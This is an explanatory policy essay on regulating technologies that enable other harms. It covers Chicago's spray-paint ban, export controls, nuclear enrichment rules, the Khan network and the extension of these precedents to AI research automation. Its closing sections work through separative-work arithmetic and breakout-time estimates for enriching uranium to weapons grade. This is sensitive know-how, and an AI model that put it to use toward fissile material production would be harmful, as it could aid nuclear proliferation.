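# Precedents for regulating technologies that enable or accelerate other hazards

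## Regulating the means of producing a harm

Governments can forbid a dangerous outcome and punish whoever causes it, as laws against murder, arson and fraud do, or they can control the equipment, materials, methods or money that make the outcome possible, cheaper or faster. For example, states license exports of machine tools because some buyers would use them to make weapon parts, international inspectors account for the uranium in enrichment plants, and bank supervisors limit how much banks may borrow. An enabling technology is a tool, material, method or capacity of this kind. The end harm is the damage that a regime is ultimately meant to prevent, such as a nuclear attack or a pandemic, and an upstream control is a rule on the enabling technology.

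Writers on AI policy have lately been asking whether the approach used in these older regimes could also govern the use of AI systems to do AI research, which might hasten many other dangers at once.

### A ban on spray paint

Chicago's ban on spray paint sales is a small, well-documented example. In the early 1990s graffiti covered more than five million square feet of the city's surfaces, although vandalism was already a crime. In May 1992 the city council prohibited shops from selling spray paint or broad permanent markers, with a $100 fine for violations. Paint makers and retailers sued. The two judges who wrote the main opinions disagreed on almost every point.

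After a six-day trial, Aspen (1993), in *National Paint & Coatings Ass'n v. City of Chicago*, found that the ban would not work. Vandals misused only about 1% of the products. Hundreds of suburban shops still sold paint, some of them less than ten minutes from the walls that vandals targeted. A police officer also described the arrest of a dealer who had sold thousands of cans from three garages. Vandals could switch to shoe polish or automotive undercoating, or scratch glass instead, which does more damage. An economist for the plaintiffs estimated that the ban would reduce spray paint sales by more than $55 million over six years. Aspen expected the ban to affect homeowners and hobbyists instead of vandals, because they would drop their projects for lack of the vandals' motivation to travel for a can.

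The appeals court reversed the ruling on legal grounds rather than better evidence. Easterbrook (1995), in *National Paint & Coatings Association v. City of Chicago*, held that the trial should never have taken place because weighing such costs and benefits is the legislature's job. He also described how the ban could work. A trip to the suburbs and the risk of a fine raise the effective price, so people would consume less. Committed vandals might carry on, but fewer teenagers would start and some would stop sooner.

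Chicago's spray-paint ban may have cut vandalism a little, but later reports don't show how much graffiti the city would have had without it. DNAinfo (2016) reported that the alderman who wrote the ban now wanted to lift it and raise the fines for illegal possession. A colleague complained that the ban sent residents to suburban shops, where they did the rest of their shopping too. According to WBBM Newsradio's *Street art endures in Chicago, regardless of spray-paint ban*, the ban survived for more than thirty years, and spray-paint murals spread across the city anyway.

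### Why law sometimes acts before the harm

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) sorts laws by when they intervene: before an act, after an act, or only after harm. Chicago tried all three. The sales ban was meant to prevent the act, the fine for carrying a spray can onto someone else's property without consent applies after an act, and the punishment for defacing a wall applies only after harm.

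Punishment after harm deters badly when the culprit is hard to find or cannot pay. In Shavell's example, an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so society would be better off without the act. If the person is punished only when harm occurs, he has a 10% chance of losing what he owns, which offsets the benefit only if he owns at least 500. A fine that is certain to be imposed for the act itself deters anyone who owns 50. In general, for a benefit *b* and a probability of harm *p*, a penalty for harm works only if the person has assets of at least *b/p*, while a certain penalty for the act requires only *b*. If the probability of harm is one in ten thousand, the penalty for harm deters only people who own at least 500,000, so punishing afterwards works worst for rare catastrophes.

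A regulator who cannot tell dangerous acts from harmless ones, however, may do better to wait for harm to occur, because harm is itself evidence of danger. Shavell observes that safety regulators mostly stick to matters they can judge with confidence and check easily. They require a hotel to install sprinklers, but they do not normally regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement. By the same logic, a plant or a machine, which an official can find and count, is easier to control than what a researcher does from hour to hour.

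### Inputs, tools and amplifiers

Some upstream controls apply to an input that is necessary to produce the harm. The standard example is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. An input that is hard to replace and comes from few suppliers is a chokepoint, and regulating it can constrain even a determined buyer. Spray paint was not a chokepoint for graffiti, because shoe polish could replace it. Some writers see advanced AI chips as a chokepoint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both depend on something that is difficult to produce and may therefore be possible to regulate.

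Other controls apply to general tools. A machine tool cuts or shapes metal, and the same model may make car engines, surgical implants or parts for a gas centrifuge. Such tools are called dual-use because they have both ordinary and dangerous uses. EU law defines the term more narrowly, as items with both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Most buyers of a general tool are harmless, so withholding it from everyone would do a great deal of damage. Regulators have to tell dangerous buyers from harmless ones, which requires knowing about people and their plans as well as about goods.

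An amplifier causes no harm by itself but makes other harms worse. The clearest case is leverage, which is an investor's assets divided by the investor's own capital. Borrowing to invest does not cause prices to fall, but it increases the share of capital the investor loses when they do. An investor who holds assets worth 100, half of them bought with borrowed money, has leverage of 2 and loses a tenth of their capital if prices fall 5%. If only 5 of the 100 is the investor's own, leverage is 20, and the same fall wipes out the capital. Because moderate borrowing is useful and there are usually no malicious actors to screen out, rules on leverage tend to limit how much is allowed rather than who may have it.

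These categories overlap. An advanced chip is a necessary input to training a large AI model and a general tool for much other computing.

### The instruments

Regulators draw on a fairly small stock of instruments, often several at a time.

| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids people to make, sell or hold the item | Chicago's rule on spray-paint sales |
| Licence | Forbids an activity until an authority approves it | Permission to operate a nuclear power plant |
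| Quantity cap | Allows an activity up to a set amount | A ceiling on leverage |
| Inspection | Sends officials to see what an operator has and does | A safety visit before a restaurant opens |
| Reporting duty | Obliges an operator to notify an authority | An exporter's notice of a suspected weapons use |
| Customer check | Obliges a seller to find out who is buying, and why | A supplier's questions about an odd order |
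| Control list | Specifies which items need a licence | The EU's list of dual-use items |
| "Catch-all" rule | Extends the licence requirement to unlisted items with a dangerous end use | An ordinary pump bound for a weapons programme |

Export control combines authorisation, record-keeping and a list of controlled items. Under the EU rules that EUR-Lex summarises, the exporter of a listed item applies for an authorisation, states the destination, end-user and end use, and keeps records for five years. An individual authorisation covers one exporter and one end-user for up to two years. General authorisations allow many exports to partners such as Japan and Canada on standard conditions. The list derives from four informal groups of supplier states. *Dual-Use Items*, a guide from Austria's economy ministry (BMWET), describes these groups, which are the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional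 military uses, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

A control list is clear because an exporter can look an item up, but no list can include every ordinary product that a weapons programme might want. Catch-all rules are meant to fill that gap. The Austrian guide gives two conditions for the EU's catch-all rule, a critical end use and knowledge of that end use.

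Much then depends on what counts as knowledge. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the US rules. An exporter has knowledge of a forbidden use if it sees a "high probability" of one or deliberately avoids finding out. Anyone who notices a red flag, meaning an abnormal circumstance in the deal, has to resolve the suspicion before shipping. The Commerce Department can also inform a company that a particular transaction carries a risk, and the company then needs a licence for goods it could otherwise have shipped freely. Related rules apply to people instead of goods, and they bar US citizens and companies from supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction anywhere, even with technology that anyone can download.

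These powers are broad, but CSET points out that they do not cover activity that officials have not flagged and that no one involved knows to be dangerous, or foreigners abroad who work with foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction. They also do not cover activity that takes place entirely inside the United States and involves no foreign person.

### What acting early gains and costs

Regulating the means of producing a harm can give earlier warning of it. A state that wants a nuclear weapon must first obtain fissile material, and the plants that make it take time to build and are hard to hide completely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly argues that outsiders can detect and monitor the largest data centres much as they can a nuclear power station.

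Regulators may also have fewer actors to watch, because only a few firms may be able to make a product that anyone could misuse. This is why chokepoints are appealing, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds the same reasoning in several proposals that would treat the supply of AI chips as non-proliferation policy treats fissile material. And some harms cannot be remedied afterwards. No court can reverse a pandemic, and the people responsible could never pay for the damage.

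The strength of these advantages depends on the technology. Chicago had a weak case for banning spray paint, even if the ban did some good, because there were hundreds of sellers nearby and the damage from graffiti was reversible.

Legitimate users, who are often the great majority, face delay, paperwork and abandoned projects. Substitution makes the trade-off worse, because the people the rule targets have the strongest reason to find another product or another seller. In export control, "foreign availability" means that a buyer who is refused can get an equivalent elsewhere. Where it exists, the control mostly moves sales from one country's firms to another's. Easterbrook's reply still deserves some weight, since a rule that only makes misuse harder will put off some people, but it applies better to teenage vandals than to a government with a weapons programme and a large budget.

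Controls that a few suppliers impose on everyone else also breed resentment. Hatz notes this complaint about the nuclear regime and about proposals for a similar "club" of advanced AI states. On one account that Hatz reviews, the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better, on the same account, because by then both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

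### AI research automation

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides this work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from an AI system that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out every step. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) also defines it broadly, as any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research and development. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems improve the systems that make the next improvements. Companies already automate part of this work, but how much is still being measured and disputed.

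In the terms used above, automating AI research looks most like an amplifier. Automating an experiment on a training method injures nobody, but Chan and colleagues are concerned that faster AI progress could bring forward destructive capabilities, including those related to weapons of mass destruction, along with the benefits. It could also speed up defences and safety research, and they leave open which effect would be larger. Toner and colleagues describe two ways automation could raise the risks of AI in general: people would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to respond to its results.

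Developers have made similar arguments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks, tracks AI self-improvement as a risk category alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and warns that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than existing oversight could identify them. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for such company frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, government agencies and international bodies, Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

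AI offers few examples of such rules, so people turn to other fields. Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the "born secret" doctrine, under which US law classifies nuclear weapon designs by default, as a precedent for restricting research ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites early guidelines that prohibited certain recombinant DNA experiments and the US rule on deemed exports, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export.

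Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons is too loose because AI is useful almost everywhere, its products are digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz answers that even a loose analogy can be useful, since it is worth learning that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the precedents, but it doesn't justify copying them.

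Export licences and customer checks take effect when something changes hands, but an AI model may speed up research inside the company that built it without being sold or exported. This difference matters for almost every instrument in the table. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment.

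## Controls on uranium enrichment and reprocessing

Producing the fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The two routes are enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the fissile isotope, above the 0.7% found in natural uranium, and reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

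Enrichment and reprocessing plants also serve the nuclear power industry. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons designers want roughly 90%. The same enrichment machines can produce either. Nearly all are now gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. One centrifuge does little enrichment, so operators connect many of them. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

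A general ban on enrichment would therefore also disadvantage countries that only want electricity. Most of them could buy fuel more cheaply abroad, but the saving is small. Even if a country's own enrichment cost three times the market price, its nuclear power would cost less than 10% more, which Wood and colleagues regard as a modest premium for a secure supply. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick, 2011) lists other reasons governments have wanted these plants, including prestige, pressure from a powerful nuclear bureaucracy and the hope of selling fuel services. A government seeking nuclear weapons can also give any of these reasons for wanting a plant.

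McGoldrick, a former American nuclear negotiator, sees little evidence that starting a nuclear power programme makes a country more likely to pursue weapons. But an enrichment or reprocessing plant, he argues, could give more influence to officials who want a bomb, and may tempt nervous neighbours to build a standby capability of their own.

### The treaty bargain and inspections

American policy on centrifuges began with the refusal of a sale to Brazil. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany to learn about the machines, and the Brazilians then tried to buy some from a German firm. The occupation authorities refused to allow the sale, although these centrifuges would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive.

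Policy on reactors, by contrast, was becoming more open. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, the United States declassified much of its civilian nuclear technology and exports gradually began. Canada supplied India with a research reactor without safeguards, partly because the two countries made the deal before the IAEA existed, as Stewart (2025) recounts in *Finally a functional regime*, a history drawn from British archives.

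Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted permanent inspections. In return, they could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that already had weapons agreed to work towards disarmament. The treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can build the plants, make weapon-usable material under inspection, and then withdraw on three months' notice. McGoldrick points out that it could then build a bomb without technically having violated the treaty.

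The IAEA's safeguards inspections are meant to detect diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to intervene, and to deter it through the risk of discovery. They cannot physically prevent it. Wood and colleagues argue that centrifuges undermine these safeguards in two ways. First, an operator can switch a fuel plant to weapons production within days, leaving little time for diplomacy. Second, a secret plant is hard to find because it uses little electricity, releases very little gas and can look like any other industrial building. Older gaseous diffusion plants were enormous and used far more electricity.

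Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, also known as full-scope safeguards, a country agrees to place all its nuclear material under inspection, but inspectors can miss material that it doesn't declare. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for undeclared work as well as check declared stocks. The protocol is voluntary. After outsiders exposed an enrichment programme that Iran had hidden for more than fifteen years, Iran signed the protocol but did not ratify it.

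Many governments also feel that the other side has not kept its half of the bargain. Wood and colleagues note that none of the original nuclear powers had disarmed and that technical help had been less generous than countries expected. Some governments have presented their own centrifuges as a protest against a permanently unequal system, so the controls had become part of their reason for wanting the technology.

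### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device using Canadian and American technology and called the test peaceful. Suppliers in the treaty already had a group, the Zangger Committee, which had drawn up a "trigger list" of items made especially for nuclear use whose export requires safeguards. But France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty either, which limited what the committee could do. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff decided to bring the main suppliers together outside the treaty. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to secret talks, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

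The IAEA published the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments. A buyer of items on the group's trigger list had to promise not to use them for a nuclear explosion, to keep them physically secure and to follow limits on transferring them to others. A buyer of an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. Suppliers also agreed to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but each government could decide what that meant.

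The supplier countries could not agree on whether a buyer had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection or only the imported ones. If inspections covered only imported facilities, a country could run a foreign reactor under safeguards while building an uninspected plant elsewhere. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted inspections to cover all facilities, but France refused. Stewart attributes much of the group's later inaction to this dispute. The Carter administration also lost interest in the group, because it cared most about reprocessing and started a separate international study of the fuel cycle. After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until 1991.

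Pakistan used this interval to buy equipment for enrichment, mostly choosing ordinary industrial parts over trigger-list goods. It was already pursuing enrichment as well as reprocessing when France, under American pressure, agreed in 1977 to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices with many everyday uses, for centrifuges. One official said that Britain would badly hurt its own trade if it treated every such export as suspect, but that some of the goods would end up in weapons work if it accepted every plausible explanation.

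Britain eventually put inverters under export control and asked eleven other countries that made them, or might be able to make them, to do the same. In October 1978 a trade official still recorded doubts that this would work. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Stewart argues that a functioning suppliers' group could have agreed such rules sooner and more evenly. This is plausible, but earlier rules would still have depended on exporters recognising orders for common components.

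The suppliers came back together only after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Iraq, too, had relied heavily on dual-use imports that the 1978 guidelines did not cover. In 1992 the group adopted a second list, covering 67 categories of dual-use equipment and materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The members also finally agreed to require full-scope safeguards for significant new exports of trigger-list items to countries without nuclear weapons. France had dropped its objection and joined the NPT that year.

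The guidelines remain voluntary. Each member applies them through its own export laws, and the group decides by consensus and has no formal means of enforcing compliance. Its 48 members share information about sales they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier. In 2008, at the request of the United States, France and Russia, the group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the full-scope rule. India could then buy reactors and fuel without putting all its facilities under inspection or joining the treaty.

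### The Khan network

The biggest known leak of enrichment technology began at Urenco, a legitimate British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for Urenco in the Netherlands and copied its centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run its enrichment programme and used his knowledge of Urenco's suppliers to buy parts across Europe. Controls on finished centrifuges did not stop him, because he had the drawings and could order components from separate firms.

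*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how Khan turned a purchasing operation for Pakistan into an export business. Iran became the first major customer in 1987 and later received two containers of centrifuges that Pakistan no longer needed. An intermediary offered help to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap. North Korea received centrifuge components and know-how.

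Libya placed the most ambitious order, asking in the late 1990s for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced Pakistani type, enough to produce material for more than ten weapons a year. Each contained about a hundred different components, so the network had to obtain roughly a million parts. It spread the work over companies and workshops in several countries and sent much of the equipment through Dubai. It also supplied Libya with machine tools and furnaces, mostly from Europe, so that the country could make components itself. Some of that equipment was not on the dual-use list. Libya also received weapon design documents but denied acting on them.

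American and other intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but their information was incomplete, and the United States had other priorities in its relations with Pakistan. Pakistan's government denied the accusations. In October 2003 American and British agencies, with German and Italian help, diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December. Khan confessed early in 2004 and received a conditional pardon. When Albright and Hinderstein wrote, Pakistan had detained many people over the affair but had not prosecuted any of them.

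Governments again closed the gaps that the case had exposed. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to maintain export controls and criminalise private trafficking. That same year, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a catch-all rule for unlisted items (Arms Control Association, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

### The 2011 criteria and agreements to forgo enrichment

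President George W. Bush wanted to end sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it. Nearly every other member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected, and some hoped to build such plants themselves one day. The members did not reach a compromise until June 2011. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) sets out its terms. A recipient must belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no outstanding IAEA findings against it, report on its export controls, follow international safety norms, and accept permanent safeguards on what it buys.

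The negotiators had more trouble agreeing on criteria that required judgements about the buyer. An earlier draft told suppliers to consider whether the buyer's region was stable and whether the buyer had a credible reason for wanting the plant. Turkey, which had large nuclear power plans and lies on the edge of the Middle East, objected until the others removed this language. Hibbs thinks the deletion changed nothing in practice, because the final text lets suppliers consider any relevant factor at their discretion. The Additional Protocol caused a similar dispute. Brazil would not sign one, so the members wrote a vague provision that also accepts a regional inspection arrangement like the one Brazil shares with Argentina.

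Hibbs reports that since 1978 the group's members have willingly transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology very rarely, and mostly to countries that already had it. This is the best evidence that the supplier controls work, at least on the sellers who accept them. The record of willing transfers doesn't include Khan's designs, which were stolen and never licensed for export.

The United States has also asked some partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement before American companies can export reactors and fuel, which gives Washington leverage. The United Arab Emirates renounced both technologies in its 2009 agreement. American officials and commentators came to call this the "gold standard", as Al-Monitor's *US Saudi Arabia sign landmark nuclear power agreement* (2026) notes. A country that keeps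 this promise has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, so nobody has to judge whether they are meant for fuel or bombs.

Saudi Arabia held out for different terms, and its July 2026 agreement with the United States opens a path to enriching uranium up to 20% on Saudi soil, possibly with American technology. The two governments must first spend two years studying whether a plant would make commercial sense. Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, but accepts a bilateral arrangement that appears to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The association, which opposes the deal, notes that Saudi officials have openly threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon. It also wants two classified side letters published because they probably contain more of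 the terms on enrichment.

The case for the agreement is that it keeps the United States involved. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute [AGSI], 2026) describes a thirty-year partnership that would bring American firms large contracts and give Washington more influence over the Saudi programme. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, who sponsored a resolution to block the agreement, called it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). The Senate rejected their resolution in December 2026 (Al-Monitor, *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). AGSI expected the agreement to take effect that month, but President Trump had insisted that cooperation also depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords with Israel. The text of the agreement does not contain that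 condition.

The United States may find it difficult to keep both the Saudi and Emirati standards, because a future partner can point to the Saudi terms and ask why it should accept the Emirati ones. If the feasibility study leads to an American-supplied enrichment plant, the United States would also have to explain how a bilateral arrangement satisfies the 2011 guidelines it helped write.

### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

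All these rules assume that a country needs foreign help to enrich uranium. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, set out to test that assumption. He told MIT News that he examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and studied the centrifuge's technical requirements. He also used declassified American and British government studies.

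Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could reach. By his account, technology was a real barrier at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up. Nextgov reported in *Expert* (2014) that fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and Kemp thought that many or most developing countries could now assemble those resources.

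Centrifuges made much smaller enrichment plants possible. America's wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people and covered forty-four acres. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a passage by Kemp saying that by the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and produce enough material for one bomb a year. A contractor's report from about 1960 advised the Atomic Energy Commission that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

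Kemp would keep the controls because he thinks they still slow the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to fissile material, and can add to the difficulties of a badly organised state. Libya is his clearest example, and Iraq may be a second. But he would put much more effort into addressing the reasons governments want weapons, such as threats from their neighbours and the status a bomb confers.

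His history is strong evidence that a competent country can build centrifuges despite the rules. It is weaker evidence about what the rules have prevented, because it covers only countries that tried and omits any government that decided not to because of the expense and the risk of exposure. A working centrifuge is also not a weapon, or even a plant that can run reliably for years.

### Why so few countries built weapons

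In 2006, the political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why there were so few nuclear powers when the number of countries able to build a bomb kept growing. Montgomery takes up this question in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. By one count he cites, states transferred sensitive nuclear technology to other states at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, and the recipients often gained little from it.

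Part of his explanation is the recipients' own abilities. Drawings and machines do not come with tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. A country that lacks engineers, precision manufacturing or capable management may be unable to use what it has bought, and the governments most eager for outside help tend to be the least able to absorb it. These problems would exist without export controls, but controls make them worse by denying a struggling programme replacements and advice.

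The Khan network is Montgomery's main example. Khan stole an incomplete and inaccurate version of a centrifuge design that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge to pursue this design and spent six years on it, while home-grown programmes that stayed with simple designs took two years on average. Libya and Iran received the same difficult machine. North Korea did better with a later Pakistani model, but it used plutonium in its first test in 2006, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward.

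Albright and Hinderstein interpret some of this history differently. They argue that Khan's drawings and components let Iran skip many difficult stages of research, and that Pakistan could not have built centrifuges without extensive foreign assistance. They also thought Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade if nobody had exposed the network. How much difference foreign help made depends largely on what each country would have done without it. The six-year figure comes from Kemp and supports both his argument and Montgomery's. If imported designs slowed Pakistan down, stopping the imports would have achieved less than the designers of the controls hoped.

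Controls and intelligence deserve more credit for the detection and disruption that followed. Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, governments learned what to look for. American and British agencies penetrated the network and followed the *BBC China*'s cargo from the factory where it was made. Knowledge of the machines later helped with the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant, including the Stuxnet computer virus. Montgomery considers the spread of centrifuges a success for non-proliferation overall, because the purchases slowed the buyers and exposed them. That judgement fits Libya well, but not the case that worries Kemp, in which a country builds a simple design at home and buys nothing that would attract attention.

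The remaining explanation is that most governments did not want a bomb enough. Montgomery attributes the early end of programmes in Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany largely to weak motives, and says the same of the more advanced efforts in Brazil and Argentina. He concedes that a lack of motivation is inherently hard to study. Kemp agrees. Countries such as Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges but never built weapons. Supplier lists cannot explain this, because these countries already had the technology the lists were meant to withhold.

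The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did more than the export control lists to shape decisions not to build nuclear weapons. It made renouncing them normal, and inspections let a government show its neighbours that it was keeping its word. Kemp also stresses that a country building a bomb would risk its trade and security ties with the United States. These motives can change much faster than an industrial base. Kemp describes most of the capable countries as satisfied with having the means to build a weapon in case they need one later.

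## Breakout time and nuclear latency as measures of capacity

A country has nuclear latency if it has the means to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, treats latency as a spectrum. At the low end, a country might mine uranium and run a research reactor. At the high end, it has large enrichment or reprocessing plants, experts in the relevant explosives, and missiles that could carry a warhead. Latency refers to capability rather than intent, while "hedging" refers to a government deliberately developing the option to build a weapon.

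An agreement that limits latency needs a way to measure it. For enrichment, governments have mostly used breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, starting from its present stocks and equipment. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that "breakout" also has a legal meaning, a country's escape from its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

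In its simplest form, breakout time is the remaining enrichment work divided by the rate at which a country's centrifuges can do it. Measuring either quantity requires a unit of enrichment work.

### Separative work

Kilograms alone make a poor unit, because a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes far more effort to produce than a kilogram of reactor fuel. The rise in concentration is no better, since it depends on what goes into the machine. A centrifuge full of pure uranium-235 spins exactly as usual and enriches nothing. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, the physicist Paul Dirac first dealt with this problem in 1941 by giving each quantity of gas a "value", its mass multiplied by a function of its concentration. If *x* is the fraction of uranium-235, the standard value function is

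*V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))*

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. In words, it measures how thoroughly the isotopes have separated, and it is closely related to entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. A plant divides its feed into an enriched product and a depleted residue known as tails. The separative work is the value of the product and tails together minus the value of the feed:

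*separative work = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + T·V(x<sub>T</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>)*

Here *P*, *T* and *F* are the masses of product, tails and feed. The result is in kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit (SWU). SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* stresses that the unit measures effort, not energy. An MIT course note adds that the total cost of an enrichment task is proportional to the separative work required. Analysts can therefore rate a centrifuge in SWU per year and compare that rate with the number of SWU a task requires.

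### Five weapons' worth of uranium

After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimated how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons at a hypothetical secret site. In its main example, the site is about the size of Fordow, one of the bombed plants, and produces about 39 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a day.

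| Starting material | Amount needed | Work still to do | Time | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | None |
| Stock labelled 5% | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 69% |
| Stock labelled 60% | 167 kg | 560 SWU | 15 days | 97% |

The last column follows from the work column. Starting from the 5% stock leaves 5,987 of the original 19,464 SWU to do, or 31%, so whoever produced that stock has already done the other 69%. Starting from the 60% stock leaves less than 3% of the work.

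Iran Watch assumes that each weapon needs 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and that the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. Because the IAEA labels stocks by their upper limit ("up to 60%"), Iran Watch treats the two stocks as enriched to 4.5% and 54%. The calculation leaves out the time needed to build the site, install the centrifuges and make a weapon from the enriched uranium.

The formula reproduces these figures. For natural uranium, the values are 176 for the 100 kg of product, 128,844 for the 22,325 kg of tails and 109,556 for the feed. Adding the product and tails values and subtracting the feed value gives 19,464 SWU.

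The early stages of enrichment take most of the work because they handle most of the material. Natural uranium is so dilute that the centrifuges have to process more than 22 tonnes of it to obtain 100 kg of product. By the time the concentration reaches 60%, only 167 kg remains. Going from 60% to 90% therefore takes only about a thirtieth of the work, even though it accounts for about a third of the increase in concentration.

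Henderson gives similar figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% requires 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from uranium enriched to 3.67% and 18 from uranium enriched to just under 20%. Garwin's example discards slightly more uranium-235 in the tails, which reduces the work but requires more feed.

A stock of highly enriched uranium also makes small sites more useful. With half as many centrifuges, Iran Watch's hypothetical site would need 992 days to make the material from natural uranium, but only 29 days from uranium already enriched to 60%. A rule that limits only the number of centrifuges therefore loses much of its effect once a country holds such a stock.

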